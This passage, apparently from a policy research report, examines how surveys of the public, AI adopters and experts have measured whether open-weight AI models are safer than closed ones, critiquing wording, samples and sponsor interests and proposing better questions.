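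"Are open-weight models less safe than closed ones?" works even worse as a yes-or-no question. The 25 who want restrictions would say yes and the 15 in the last row would say no. The first 40 could say yes if they took "less safe" to mean easier to misuse, or no if they took it to mean worse for society. The 20 who see no difference should say no, but some might guess or go along with the question's suggestion. So anywhere from 25 to 85 could say yes.

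The tendency to agree would also distort answers to the single statements. If half of the 20 people who see no difference agreed with whatever they read, 75 would agree that open models add risk and 65 would agree that openness makes AI safer. Both majorities would grow without anyone changing their view of open weights.

### Questions that would separate these views

A better survey would first describe the choice without using "open source" or "weights". It could say, "A company has built one of the most capable AI models in the world. It could let anyone download the model, run it on their own computers and change it. Or it could keep the model on its own computers and let people use it through an app or website." People would then compare two ways of releasing the same model, so their opinions of particular companies or countries would be less likely to influence their answers. The survey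 could then ask six questions that cover the different meanings of "safer" separately.

| | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If anyone could download the model, would it be easier or harder for people to use it to harm others? | Easier; harder; no difference; don't know |
| 2 | Would it be easier or harder for people to find the model's faults and defend against attacks? | Easier; harder; no difference; don't know |
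| 3 | If a hospital used the model, where would patients' records be safer? | With a copy on the hospital's computers; with the company's online service; no difference; don't know |
| 4 | If anyone could download the model, would it be more or less likely to do things its user did not want? | More likely; less likely; no difference; don't know |
| 5 | Taking everything together, which choice would leave people safer? | Letting anyone download it; keeping it on the company's computers; no difference; don't know |
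| 6 | Which of these rules should apply to the company? | It may publish the model freely; it may publish it only after independent safety tests; it may give it only to approved users; it must keep it on its own computers; don't know |

Questions 1, 5 and 6 would separate the four groups in the example. The first 40 people would answer "easier" to question 1 but prefer downloads in question 5. The group of 25 would also answer "easier", then choose one of the stricter rules in question 6. The group of 20 would answer "no difference" to questions 1 and 5, and the last 15 would answer "harder" and prefer downloads. Question 6 might also show that some of the 40 want safety tests before release. That view is close to Amodei's position and would show up in none of the three headlines.

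The survey should give half the respondents the answers in reverse order, since some people favour whichever option comes first. It could also put question 5 before the detailed questions for half of them, to see whether thinking about misuse or hospitals first changes their overall judgement. The published results should include the "don't know" answers to every question, because a large number would mean many people have not yet formed a view.

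This set also has weaknesses. Few members of the public can judge question 4, and specialists might want to know whether the downloaded copy would come with filters. Six questions take longer than one. If a pollster lacks space for all six, questions 1, 5 and 6 would be the best to keep.

### An experiment that seems to be missing

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to different wordings of a question about open and closed AI models. Without such an experiment, nobody can say how much of the opposition in the 2023 poll came from the phrase "open sourcing powerful AI models" and how much from a settled opinion.

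Researchers have run similar experiments on other language about AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, published in June 2026, tests whether describing AI systems in human terms changes people's views. Participants answered questions, read texts in either human-like or plain language, and then answered again. Another group read articles about severe risks from AI, to check whether a single reading session could shift opinions at all.

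In a simpler experiment on open weights, a pollster could ask half of a sample whether companies should be allowed to "open-source" their most powerful models, and the other half whether companies should be allowed to "let anyone download and change" them. With a simple random sample of 1,000 people split evenly, the pollster would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 9 percentage points. Weighting the answers to match the population makes the estimates less precise. With weighting like that in the institute's 2026 poll, the difference would have to be about 12 points for the same chance of detection. Several effects in this section are larger than 12 points, so one ordinary opinion poll would be enough for a first test.

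## Surveys of organisations that use AI

Several surveys of AI adopters, meaning organisations that buy, build with or use AI, have covered open models since 2023. No published one appears to have asked directly whether open-weight or closed frontier models are safer. Most of their safety questions are about an organisation's control over its own data and systems. Companies and non-profits with a stake in open source paid for many of the surveys.

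The older results also come from a different market. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports on traffic through Vercel's AI gateway, which gives developers access to many models. Open-weight models' share of that traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Vercel's customers aren't typical of all companies, but after a change that large, a preference a company stated in 2023, or even in January 2026, is weak evidence of what it would choose now.

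### Two surveys from 2023

In 2023 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts Linux and many other open-source projects, surveyed organisations about generative AI. Hermansen (2024), in *LF Research GenAI Survey Report Reveals That Open Models Offer Greater Value*, presents the survey as helping to settle several questions, the first being "Which type is safer". In the most quoted result, 41% of respondents preferred open-source generative AI, 9% preferred proprietary AI, and the other half gave some other answer. A company may prefer open models because they are cheaper or easier to adapt, so this result doesn't show which type respondents think is safer.

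The foundation also reported that respondents did not see proprietary systems as more secure. This suggests that businesses in 2023 did not regard closed models as the secure option, but it doesn't show that they thought open models were more secure, since they may have seen no difference.

The foundation has an interest in these findings. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), its executive director, Jim Zemlin, presented the 41% and 9% in a speech that warned of a drift towards closed models. The way the foundation recruited respondents may also have favoured open source. The Linux Foundation's *2024 Generative AI Survey* (2024) offered anyone who qualified and finished it a 30% discount on the foundation's online courses, which would appeal most to people who already work with open-source software. If the foundation recruited similarly in 2023, companies with no interest in open source were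 probably under-represented.

OpenUK, which represents British businesses working in open technology, published its own poll on 31 October 2023, just before the UK government's AI Safety Summit. *OpenUK shares results of AI opinion poll 2023* (Angert, 2023) reports that 83% of business professionals believed open AI models were important for creating "transparency and security" in business processes and technical infrastructure. The announcement gives neither the number of respondents nor the answer options. The item also combines transparency and security in one question, and respondents who considered open models important for security could still think closed ones more secure.

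Respondents did not endorse everything OpenUK (2023) put to them. Only 35% associated openness in AI with speed of innovation, while 87% associated it with transparency in how algorithms make decisions. The 83% therefore probably reflects a real liking for transparency, though it may be weak evidence about security. OpenUK also had a commitment to defend, since its board had voted unanimously in July 2023 to partner with Meta in launching Llama 2.

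### When "open source" covers more than models

A company that uses only a closed model still depends on open-source software, such as the libraries (packages of reusable code) its programmers use to connect the model to its other software. A survey about "open source AI" may therefore be mostly about software that users of closed models also need.

For Anaconda's August 2024 survey, the company and the research firm ETR questioned 100 people involved in their organisations' decisions about AI and data science technology. THE Journal's *Report Highlights Security Concerns of Open Source AI* gives the main results. Security risks were the most important challenge of using open-source components for 29% of respondents. Some 32% had accidentally exposed vulnerabilities, and 10% had accidentally installed malicious code. Six in ten of those who had installed malicious code, or about six people,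 called the incident very or extremely significant.

These incidents concern components in general, so they can't show whether a downloaded language model is more dangerous than a closed one. Malicious code in a Python library could harm a company whichever kind of model it used. Another item, on relying on incorrect information from AI, applies equally to closed models. Anaconda sells a curated collection of open-source libraries, which its report recommends as a way to reduce the risks. It therefore has an interest in persuading companies that open source is worth using but unsafe without help.

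McKinsey, the Mozilla Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropy, ran the largest survey of this kind before 2026. They surveyed more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries and published the results in 2025. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, and Mozilla campaigns for open source. McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI* reports that 63% of respondents' organisations used an open-source AI model and that 76% of respondents expected to use more open-source AI in the coming years.

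Under a heading about the challenges of open-source AI tools, McKinsey reports that 62% of respondents had concerns about cybersecurity, 54% about complying with regulations and 50% about infringing intellectual property. But it describes these as concerns "when engaging with AI tools", which would include closed ones. It doesn't give separate figures for open and closed tools, so we can't tell from these results whether respondents thought open source was riskier.

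McKinsey's examples of open-source technology also vary widely. They include small models that fit on a laptop, Nvidia's NeMo software for building models, and DeepSeek-R1, which was close to the frontier at the time. They also include Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, although its weights were never available to download. A respondent thinking of these examples would have struggled to give one answer about the safety of them all.

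The Open Source Initiative's *The 2026 State of Open Source Report* (2026) summarises a still broader 2026 survey by Perforce OpenLogic, which sells support for open-source software. The survey drew more than 700 responses from people who use such software at work. Of these, 55% gave avoiding dependence on one vendor as a reason for adopting open source, as did 63% in the EU and UK. Security updates were the most persistent difficulty for organisations of every size, and 20% had no specific process for dealing with newly disclosed flaws. The summary includes no results about AI models. The figures are relevant only because an organisation slow to update its ordinary software would probably be slow to replace a faulty downloaded model.

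OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) notes that people now talk about "open-weight" models rather than "open-source" ones. Most adopter surveys still use the term "open-source".

### Control, preference and use in 2026

Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, published a survey in April 2026 of 500 IT decision-makers in the UK, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. Mitchell (2026), in *UK firms back open source to bolster AI sovereignty*, reports the answers of the 100 in the UK. Asked about the most valuable benefits of open source for building trust in AI over the next three years, 87% chose transparency and easier auditing, 82% chose customisation, and 80% chose control over how AI is built and where it runs. Because the question asked only about benefits, respondents could not use it to say that open source makes AI harder to trust.

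Red Hat also found that 89% of the UK respondents, and 77% across all five countries, wanted regulation to require open-source principles such as transparency, auditability and open-source licensing. Respondents were probably endorsing transparency and auditing and paying less attention to the licences, since a rule requiring open-source licences would shut out Claude and GPT, which many of these companies presumably use.

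Two questions about losing access to a provider were more informative. Of the UK respondents, 67% had a defined exit strategy in case their main AI provider restricted its service, yet 43% expected a restriction to have a moderate to significant effect on their business. Losing access is a real safety concern for adopters, as the American export-control order that took two Claude models offline showed. Open weights can help, although a company that rents an open-weight model from a single host can also be cut off.

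The best-known result in favour of closed models comes from a survey for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports the answers of 100 senior executives at some of the world's 2,000 largest companies. Over a third preferred closed models, and this share had risen steadily since March 2024. Their reasons were fast improvement in quality, a shortage of AI specialists in their companies and, to the surprise of Wang and colleagues, data security. About 80% were comfortable getting models directly from the developers instead of through a cloud company, up from about 40%.

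That is some evidence against the common assumption that companies feel safer when they run a model themselves. A company with few specialists may reasonably doubt that its own servers are more secure than OpenAI's. But the executives were judging whether they trusted a supplier with their data, and might have had no view on whether publishing weights is dangerous.

SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers in May 2026 and asked what they used. Among those adding AI to applications, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, according to SlashData. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, writes that 51% of those using open models had put them into production, compared with 63% of those using closed ones. Multiplying these rates by the share using each kind shows that about 40% of all developers adding AI to applications had open models in production and 45% had closed ones, a much smaller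 gap.

Developers who had stopped using open models mostly blamed integration, maintenance and complexity, which are not safety concerns. When Mozilla announced the report, it called for more investment in the infrastructure around open models and urged companies to own their AI systems instead of renting them.

Usage figures count requests or text instead of people, so they can differ greatly from the results of such surveys. ITPro's *Open source AI models are cheaper than closed source competitors* reports that closed models accounted for around 80% of use in data from OpenRouter, another service that gives developers access to many models. Closed models could handle most of the traffic even if most developers used open models for some of their work. Frank Nagle, who analysed the data with Daniel Yue, named "perceived safety" among the reasons companies stay with closed models. This is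 plausible, but usage data can't show why people chose a model.

ITPro also mentions a survey by IBM, which owns Red Hat and publishes open-weight models. In it, 51% of companies using open-source AI reported a positive return, compared with 41% of other companies. This result concerns financial returns and isn't evidence that companies trust the models' safety.

### What security officers worry about

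Surveys by security firms also ask about the respondent's own organisation. CSC, which sells protection for internet domains, surveyed chief information security officers, the executives responsible for protecting a company's computers and data. In *How AI is Affecting Enterprise Security Leaders*, CSC reports that 98% were concerned about giving outside AI systems access to company data. This concern applies both to closed models and to open-weight models run on someone else's servers. Because nearly everyone was concerned, the result also can't be used to distinguish companies that see a serious danger from those that are merely careful.

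Respondents to a 2026 survey by CyberEdge, a research firm that works for security vendors, rated "proprietary" large language models the hardest to secure of 14 IT components. The result is too ambiguous to show whether open or closed models are safer, because "proprietary" could mean either a closed model or one that a company has built or adapted for itself, which might well have started from open weights.

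BCG, a consultancy, found that 89% of companies had faced attacks involving AI in the previous 12 months, and that 35% had suffered significant financial or operational damage. BCG expects more attacks as powerful open-source models become easier to get, but the 89% figure doesn't show how many companies faced attacks that used open-weight models.

Cyberhaven, a security firm, does name open-weight models in its *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026), though it measured use rather than opinions. It found that Chinese open-weight models accounted for half of "endpoint-based" use, meaning AI on employees' own machines, among its customers. Cyberhaven sells tools that track company data, so it gains if employers worry about such use. A model that runs entirely on a laptop doesn't send data to China, but an employer may not know that the model is there or whether anyone has tampered with it.

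### Whose safety the questions measure

Sorting the items by the four meanings of "safer" shows how unevenly these surveys cover them.

| Meaning of "safer" | What adopter surveys have measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Less useful to people who want to do harm | Attacks on the respondent's own company (BCG) | Whether the attackers used open-weight models, and whether release made the attacks more likely |
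| Safer for the organisation that uses it | Security and transparency (OpenUK); faulty or malicious components (Anaconda); loss of a provider (Red Hat); data security (Wang and colleagues); outside access to data (CSC) | A direct comparison of open-weight and closed frontier models |
| Less likely to act against its user's intentions | Rules for supervising AI agents (Red Hat) | Whether release type makes any difference to how agents behave |
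| Better for society overall | Fair competition (OpenUK); regulation (Red Hat) | A judgement that also counts the possible harm |

Most of the safety items fall in the second row, as expected, since a company buying AI has to protect its own records and keep its services running, and its staff know something about both. They have much less reason to know whether publishing the model they use would help someone in another country make a weapon.

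None of these surveys covers whether an adopter's choice of model could harm people other than the organisation and its customers. That choice has little effect on misuse, because once a developer publishes weights, criminals can get them whether or not a particular bank downloads them. So a bank could sensibly prefer an open-weight model for its own security and still wish that nobody had published it, but an adopter survey would record only that the bank preferred the model.

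Red Hat's question about agents has the same limit. 87% of its UK respondents used AI agents, but only 25% had strong rules for supervising them. Weak supervision is worrying with any kind of model, but an organisation with this problem would not necessarily be better off with a closed one.

### Two headlines that seem to conflict

In 2023, 9% of the Linux Foundation's survey respondents preferred proprietary AI, compared with over a third of Andreessen Horowitz's in January 2026. The difference has several possible causes, so it does not by itself show that businesses have turned against open models.

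The answer options alone could account for it. In the Linux Foundation's survey, 41% preferred open source, 9% preferred proprietary and 50% gave another answer. Suppose the foundation had allowed only two answers and the undecided half had split evenly:

| | Preferred open | Preferred closed | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux Foundation's result | 41% | 9% | 50% |
| Same people, forced to choose | 66% | 34% | Not offered |

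The share preferring closed models would have risen from 9% to just over a third without anyone changing their mind. Wang and colleagues don't say which answers the executives they surveyed could choose from, so this may not be what happened. But the middle group is large enough to matter, since more than 70% of respondents in McKinsey's survey were open to using either kind.

The questions also covered different things. The Linux Foundation asked about generative AI "technologies", which can include tools and libraries, while Andreessen Horowitz asked about models. A respondent might well want open tools and a closed model.

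The samples differed even more. Andreessen Horowitz surveyed executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million and left out startups, which Wang and colleagues say often use open models that they have fine-tuned. The research company that ran the survey picked participants from its own database, and according to the published notes, these participants may be more advanced in AI than most companies. The Linux Foundation's respondents probably knew and liked open source better than most. SlashData's results suggest that company size matters too. Among users of closed models, the share running them in production rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while the share among users of open models hardly changed with company size. Location could also matter, since Carey gives open-source AI adoption as 89% in Greater China and East Asia and 70% in Western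 Europe.

Chance is a less likely explanation. Even a random sample of 100 people can miss the true figure by about nine percentage points in either direction, but the gap between 9% and a third is larger than that.

Some of the change could be real. Andreessen Horowitz found a growing preference for closed models across its three surveys, which presumably asked similar questions of similar companies. That is better evidence of a trend than any comparison with the Linux Foundation's results. Nobody can tell precisely how much of the difference comes from the question wording, the answer options, the sample or the timing without asking both groups the same question. The two headline findings may not conflict, because if "over a third" of respondents prefer closed models, a larger share could still prefer open ones.

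### When one employee answers for a company

Individuals answered each of these surveys, although reports on them often refer to what "organisations" or "enterprises" believe. The Linux Foundation's 2024 survey was open to professionals who knew how their organisations used generative AI. Perforce OpenLogic's respondents ranged from engineers to chief executives. SlashData surveyed developers, and Andreessen Horowitz surveyed people at vice-president level or above.

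People with different jobs in an organisation have different worries about AI models. At a bank, a programmer may like an open-weight model because it is easy to inspect and adapt. The head of security may worry that someone has tampered with the download, and the legal department may want a supplier that accepts liability. If 100 banks each had a programmer who prefers open models and a head of security who prefers closed ones, the share of banks recorded as preferring open models would be 100% in a survey of the programmers and 0% in a survey of the heads of security.

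It is often unclear who in an organisation should answer survey questions about safety. Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu surveyed more than 300 security professionals in 2026 about how their organisations secure AI. At fewer than half of the organisations, the chief information security officer or central security leadership was mainly accountable for AI security decisions (Zeltser, 2026, *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*). At one in eight, several leaders shared accountability and none was mainly responsible. Another one in eight had not decided who was accountable. So about a quarter of these organisations had no one person who could clearly speak for them on AI security.

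One employee can still be a good source on some facts, such as whether the company has a written exit strategy or pays for a particular service, but only if the employee is in a position to know. An executive who lists the company's approved models, for example, may leave out those that staff have downloaded themselves. An employee's opinion is harder to attribute to the company, because a company has no view on the safety of open weights until someone with the authority to set policy adopts one.

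Surveys of individuals also count companies unevenly. Several engineers at one large firm could each respond, so 700 responses may represent fewer than 700 organisations. A better survey would question people in several roles at each company and report how often they disagreed. It would also ask whether the organisation had an official policy on open-weight models and include "we have not decided" as an answer.

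### The comparison that is still missing

Some questionnaires come close to comparing open and closed models directly but ask about only one of them. The Linux Foundation has surveyed producers and users of generative AI models about open strategies. The survey asks users for their three main challenges in adopting open models, but has no matching question about closed ones. It also asks for the top three ethical considerations when an organisation produces, uses or hosts open models, so a respondent who thought closed models raised worse ethical problems could not say so there. The survey's introduction defines "model producer" and "model user" but not "open".

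The survey question that came closest to asking directly about danger went to individual programmers. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed more than 1,000 developers and technologists about open and closed AI (Yepis, *Are young developers the driving force behind open-source AI?*). According to *Stack Overflow developers strongly prefer open source AI*, an article that survives on an unofficial copy site, 44% believed open-source AI poses a security risk and 48% disagreed. If those figures are right, respondents were almost evenly divided. But the question did not cover closed AI, and many of the 44% might have said that it poses a security risk too.

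For organisations, a fair comparison would also have to separate the release of the weights from the place where the model runs. It could ask about the security of four arrangements for the same task:

1. An open-weight model on the organisation's own servers.
2. The same open-weight model on a hosting company's servers.
3. A closed model of similar ability on its developer's servers.
4. That closed model through a cloud company.

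The difference between the first two answers would show how much respondents value keeping data in-house. The difference between the second and third would be a closer measure of their opinion of open weights, since the data leaves the organisation in both cases. Existing surveys don't separate the two, so a company that likes to keep its records on its own machines can appear to believe that open-weight models are safer.

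Adopters could also give useful answers about misuse, because they are among its targets. A survey could ask security officers whether they would expect more or fewer successful attacks on their organisation if the developer of a leading closed model published its weights, given that their own staff could use the model too. The answers would still be opinions, but they would be about misuse, which is the main danger in the dispute.

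## Surveys of AI experts and policy organisations

No published expert survey appears to have asked directly whether open-weight models are less safe than closed ones, although AI researchers and policy specialists have more reason than most adopters to think about how strangers might misuse a published model. Some researchers have asked experts what developers should do with powerful models, and others have included open release in a broader question. Governments and think tanks have also gathered expert views by inviting written comments or by having people who disagree negotiate a shared text.

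### GovAI's statement and its exception

GovAI ran the first of these surveys in April and May 2023. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) reports that 51 of the 92 experts invited replied. GovAI asked them how far they agreed with 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. The term covered companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or beats people across a wide range of mental tasks), along with Microsoft and Meta.

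One statement opposed open-sourcing "powerful" models unless the lab could first show that doing so was "sufficiently safe". Of the 51 respondents, 43 agreed (84%), seven disagreed (14%) and one did neither.

Quoting the 84% without the exception makes these experts sound opposed to open release in general. GovAI had originally titled the statement "No open-sourcing", but changed this to "no unsafe open-sourcing" in the paper to avoid misconceptions.

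With the exception included, agreeing means believing that a developer should have to show a powerful model is safe before publishing it. The table lists four possible views, what each would mean for three imaginary models, and how someone with that view would probably have answered.

| View | Model shown to be safe | Tests inconclusive | Model shown to be dangerous | Answer to GovAI's statement |
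|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always publish | Publish | Publish | Publish | Disagree |
| Publish unless someone shows danger | Publish | Publish | Withhold | Disagree |
| Publish only once shown to be safe | Publish | Withhold | Withhold | Agree |
| Never publish powerful models | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | Either |

Respondents could agree with the statement in the last row because it restricts release, or disagree because it allows exceptions. So the seven who disagreed may not all have supported open weights.

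Those who agreed could also differ greatly over what "sufficiently safe" means. One expert might accept a developer's own refusal tests and allow nearly every release, while another might require testing with a more aggressive version of OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning and allow almost none. The statement leaves open which models are "powerful" and who would judge the developer's evidence.

Even so, most of these experts would have placed the burden of proof on the developer. That view is hard to reconcile with the open letter of July 2026, whose signatories object to treating closed systems as safer by default.

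The 84% agreement was close to the survey's average of 85%, but the level of disagreement was more unusual. On average, 5% of respondents disagreed with a statement, and only two of the 50 statements drew more disagreement than this one. Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement throughout the survey, because experts could endorse an idea without considering how it would work.

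Another of GovAI's statements, with no safety exception, was that labs should "strongly consider" releasing powerful models only through an API, which would rule out publishing the weights. About 76% agreed and 8% disagreed. This is more direct evidence of support for closed release, but respondents could think labs should consider API-only release without thinking they should adopt it. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that firmer wording might have lowered agreement.

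A poll on the website YouCongress is also conditional, since it concerns a ban on open-source models that people could use to create weapons of mass destruction. Two people could both vote for the ban even if one thinks that no existing model qualifies and the other thinks that several do. Their votes would show that they agree about extremely dangerous models, where agreement is easy, but not how dangerous each thinks a model must be to justify a ban.

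### Open release inside a broader question

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts to rate 27 measures for reducing risks from the largest models. None was solely about open weights. The closest was "deploying powerful models in stages", in which a developer starts with a few users and widens API access as it gains confidence from monitoring. The developer would have to complete these stages before open-sourcing the model.

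Each expert gave one rating per type of risk, covering both gradual access and the extra step before open-sourcing. An expert who thought that gradual access works well for a closed model but that the extra step achieves little could not rate the two separately. Some of the written comments suggest this view. Experts noted that bad actors could wait for the full release, and that stages might be less useful if the developer was going to publish the weights anyway.

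The researchers had asked a more direct question in a trial with 15 people at a conference in June 2024. One measure in that version was to publish weights only if no substantial harm had emerged over a sufficient period of API access. They later cut the list from 37 measures to 27 and reduced this one to the added sentence about open-sourcing.

Agreement also meant only that an expert thought a measure would reduce risk, assuming that the law required it, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw it. An expert could therefore agree that delaying open release would reduce the risk of biological attacks and still oppose the delay because it would harm science. Uuk and colleagues warn readers not to treat the ratings as endorsements.

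Another problem with the whole survey is that experts didn't rate the measures separately for open-weight and closed models. Its instructions gave both GPT-4o, a closed model, and Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight one, as examples of the models in question. But several of the measures, including filters, work reliably only while the developer keeps the weights private. Between 51% and 84% of the experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that filtering a model's inputs and outputs would be effective, and 98% considered it technically feasible, but these ratings cover both kinds of model.

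The experts' comments on open weights are more revealing than their ratings. Some pointed out that fine-tuning restrictions, identity checks and unlearning would be difficult to apply to open models. One strongly opposed forcing open-source models to close. When the researchers asked for further ideas, the suggestions included banning open access above some threshold of risk or capability, and forbidding any irreversible release of weights before an evaluation. The experts disagreed about open weights, but the survey did not measure how many held each view.

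### A survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers

A much larger survey seems to point in the opposite direction from GovAI's. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed AI researchers around the world and published a first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) later analysed 4,260 of the responses. Most respondents agreed with the statement "Advanced AI models should be open-source".

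O'Donovan and colleagues knew that people dispute the meaning of "open source" and chose not to define it. They therefore caution that the answers depend on what each respondent took the term to mean.

The two surveys' results are compatible. A researcher could believe that advanced models should generally be open and also that a developer should show a model to be safe before releasing it openly. The UCL team's item made no exception for dangerous models, so a researcher with both views had to either agree with a statement they found too broad or disagree with a goal they supported.

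The item also didn't mention safety. Researchers may want open models because they are easier to study, or because they distrust the companies that control closed ones. In the same survey, a majority agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, where having models to download and examine would help many people in their work.

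When asked what worried them most about AI, these researchers most often named malicious use (11%), followed by other kinds of misuse (10%). Concentration of power was named by 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues compared these worries by gender, type of employer and several attitudes to AI, but not by views on open source. That comparison would be an easy way to find out whether people who fear malicious use are less keen on open models.

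### Specialists in security and extreme risks

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* presents a 2026 survey of 111 American national security practitioners and experts, including current and former officials and military officers. They answered up to 70 questions. The institute's summary includes no findings about open weights.

Some of the findings bear on the argument about attackers and defenders. In cybersecurity, 81% of respondents said AI was very likely to improve every defensive capability they were asked about, yet 57% expected it to favour attackers in the near term. For biological and chemical weapons, 52% said AI favours offence, and only 12% thought defence was keeping pace. This matches the view that open weights are more dangerous in biology than in hacking, but it is weak support for restricting them, because a respondent who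 thinks AI favours attackers might conclude either that nobody should publish powerful models or that poorly funded defenders urgently need them.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the project and was a partner in it. The paper by Uuk and colleagues has six authors, three of whom also worked at the institute. These ties are a reason to check the questions and the choice of respondents carefully, though they don't make either set of answers wrong.

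The security survey closed on 15 July 2026, the day before Hugging Face announced its breach and nine days before the open letter, so respondents could not take either into account.

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, surveyed attendees. The organisers published the answers of 59 people. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%. The survey covered risks, timelines and where to spend resources, but not whether to release model weights.

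The closest result was that 43 of the 59 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize lasting power. Supporters of open weights could cite this as concern about a few companies controlling AI, though opponents could reply that someone trying to seize power can download a model too. The survey doesn't support either interpretation because it didn't ask about release.

### Who counts as an expert

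At that summit, the typical attendee put the chance of catastrophe at one in four. In the UCL team's survey, only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. The questions were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the two groups clearly think about AI differently, and a headline about what "AI experts" believe could refer to either group.

The number of people who replied also says little about how well a survey represents its group.

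| Survey | People invited | Responses analysed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | 92 | 51 | 55% |
| Uuk and colleagues | 303 | 76 | 25% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, based on the 7,595 people who started the survey. They analysed answers from only about 4% of the people they emailed.

GovAI's survey is the smallest, but it is the most informative about the views of everyone invited. Between 47% and 91% of the 92 experts on its list would have agreed with its statement on open-sourcing. The lower figure assumes that all 41 who didn't respond would have rejected the statement, and the higher figure assumes that all 41 would have accepted it. For the UCL team's survey, the same method would allow almost any result, because the views of 96% of the people invited are unknown. The UCL survey's advantage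 is that the team drew names at random from people who had published AI papers, whereas GovAI chose each person.

For GovAI's survey, Schuett and colleagues looked for people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and they acknowledge that their list probably favoured people they knew. About half of the respondents worked at AI labs. Of the 33 who let GovAI publish their names, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at Hugging Face and none listed Meta as an affiliation. The sample may therefore have included few people who build and share open models for a living. Employees of closed developers also have a commercial reason to favour API access, though in this survey lab employees were slightly less supportive of both statements than other respondents.

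Different response rates between groups can skew a sample further. About 12% of the industry experts whom Uuk and colleagues invited took part, compared with 29% of those at non-profits, as calculated from their published percentages. They suggest that academics and non-profit staff may be more worried about AI than people in industry. If so, the low industry response made the respondents more cautious as a group than the experts invited.

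Some well-informed people rarely answer surveys. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to a survey of AI researchers, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. She generally doesn't reply when strangers email to ask for more work, and she suspects that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to have their views heard.

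The same specialists can also appear in several surveys. At least three people took part in both GovAI's survey and the one by Uuk and colleagues, and Lennart Heim, who helped write GovAI's survey, answered the other. Surveys that overlap in this way are not fully independent evidence when they agree.

The summit survey had a related problem. One critic complained that the organisers had chosen attendees partly for their beliefs, given them essays promoting certain priorities and then polled them on those priorities. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays, but accepted that they shared a general outlook. Such a survey can show what people within one school of thought disagree about, but not how many experts belong to it.

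### The US government's consultation

In February 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a list of questions about AI models with widely available weights and let anyone reply. President Biden had ordered the consultation in October 2023. The agency asked how to define "widely available", what benefits these models bring, what the government should do about them, and how their risks compare with those of models whose weights are private.

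The agency received more than 300 comments, including submissions from OpenAI, Meta, Mozilla, Hugging Face, academics, campaigners and members of the public. Respondents could reject the assumptions behind a question, explain their reasoning and attach evidence, which they couldn't do on a five-point scale. But people with a financial stake or a strong opinion are the most likely to write a long submission, and one campaign can generate many similar letters. Counting the comments for and against restrictions would therefore be a poor measure of expert opinion.

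The NTIA used the comments as evidence, along with published research, rather than counting them as votes. It compared three options: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. In July 2024 it chose the second, because it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future.

This was a judgement by officials about the evidence in 2024. Citing it as proof that the government, or the experts it consulted, found open-weight models safe overstates it. The comments are the useful part for studying expert opinion. They are public and mostly signed, so readers can see the reasons each organisation gave and what it stood to gain.

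### A questionnaire for developers

For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute sends AI developers a questionnaire about their safety practices. A panel of outside experts then grades each company using the answers and public information. Some companies have declined to reply.

In 2025 the index included a measure of how well companies protect their safeguards from fine-tuning, which gives a large advantage to developers that keep their weights private. Resistance to fine-tuning is reasonable to assess, but including it means that the scoring already counts open release as a weakness. The grades are therefore not independent evidence that open-weight developers are less safe.

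Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which mainly sell closed models, got the three highest grades in 2025. The panel graded many other practices too, so openness explains at most part of the difference in grades. The questionnaire is most useful for learning facts that only a company knows, such as which tests it ran before a release. The companies' answers are official positions and can't show what their researchers privately think about open weights.

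### The text negotiated at Carnegie's meeting

In April 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, brought together people with opposing views on open models for several days of discussion in Italy. Eighteen people signed the resulting text, *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024). The signatories included employees of Meta, Hugging Face, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from OpenAI or a Chinese developer. Elizabeth Seger, whose 2023 paper argued against publishing some future models, also signed.

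The signatories set out seven points of "emerging consensus":

1. Open and closed models both have legitimate roles, but some models, especially future ones, may need a more restricted release.
2. Openness is a spectrum, and publishing weights is only one part of it.
3. Publishing weights tends to increase both a model's benefits and its harms, though not always equally.
4. Release decisions should depend on marginal risks and benefits, with stricter testing for more capable models.
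5. There was no compelling evidence that a major company had published an open model it clearly should not have.
6. Release decisions involve value judgements, so the people who make them should be consistent and explain their reasons.
7. Open models are different from open-source software.

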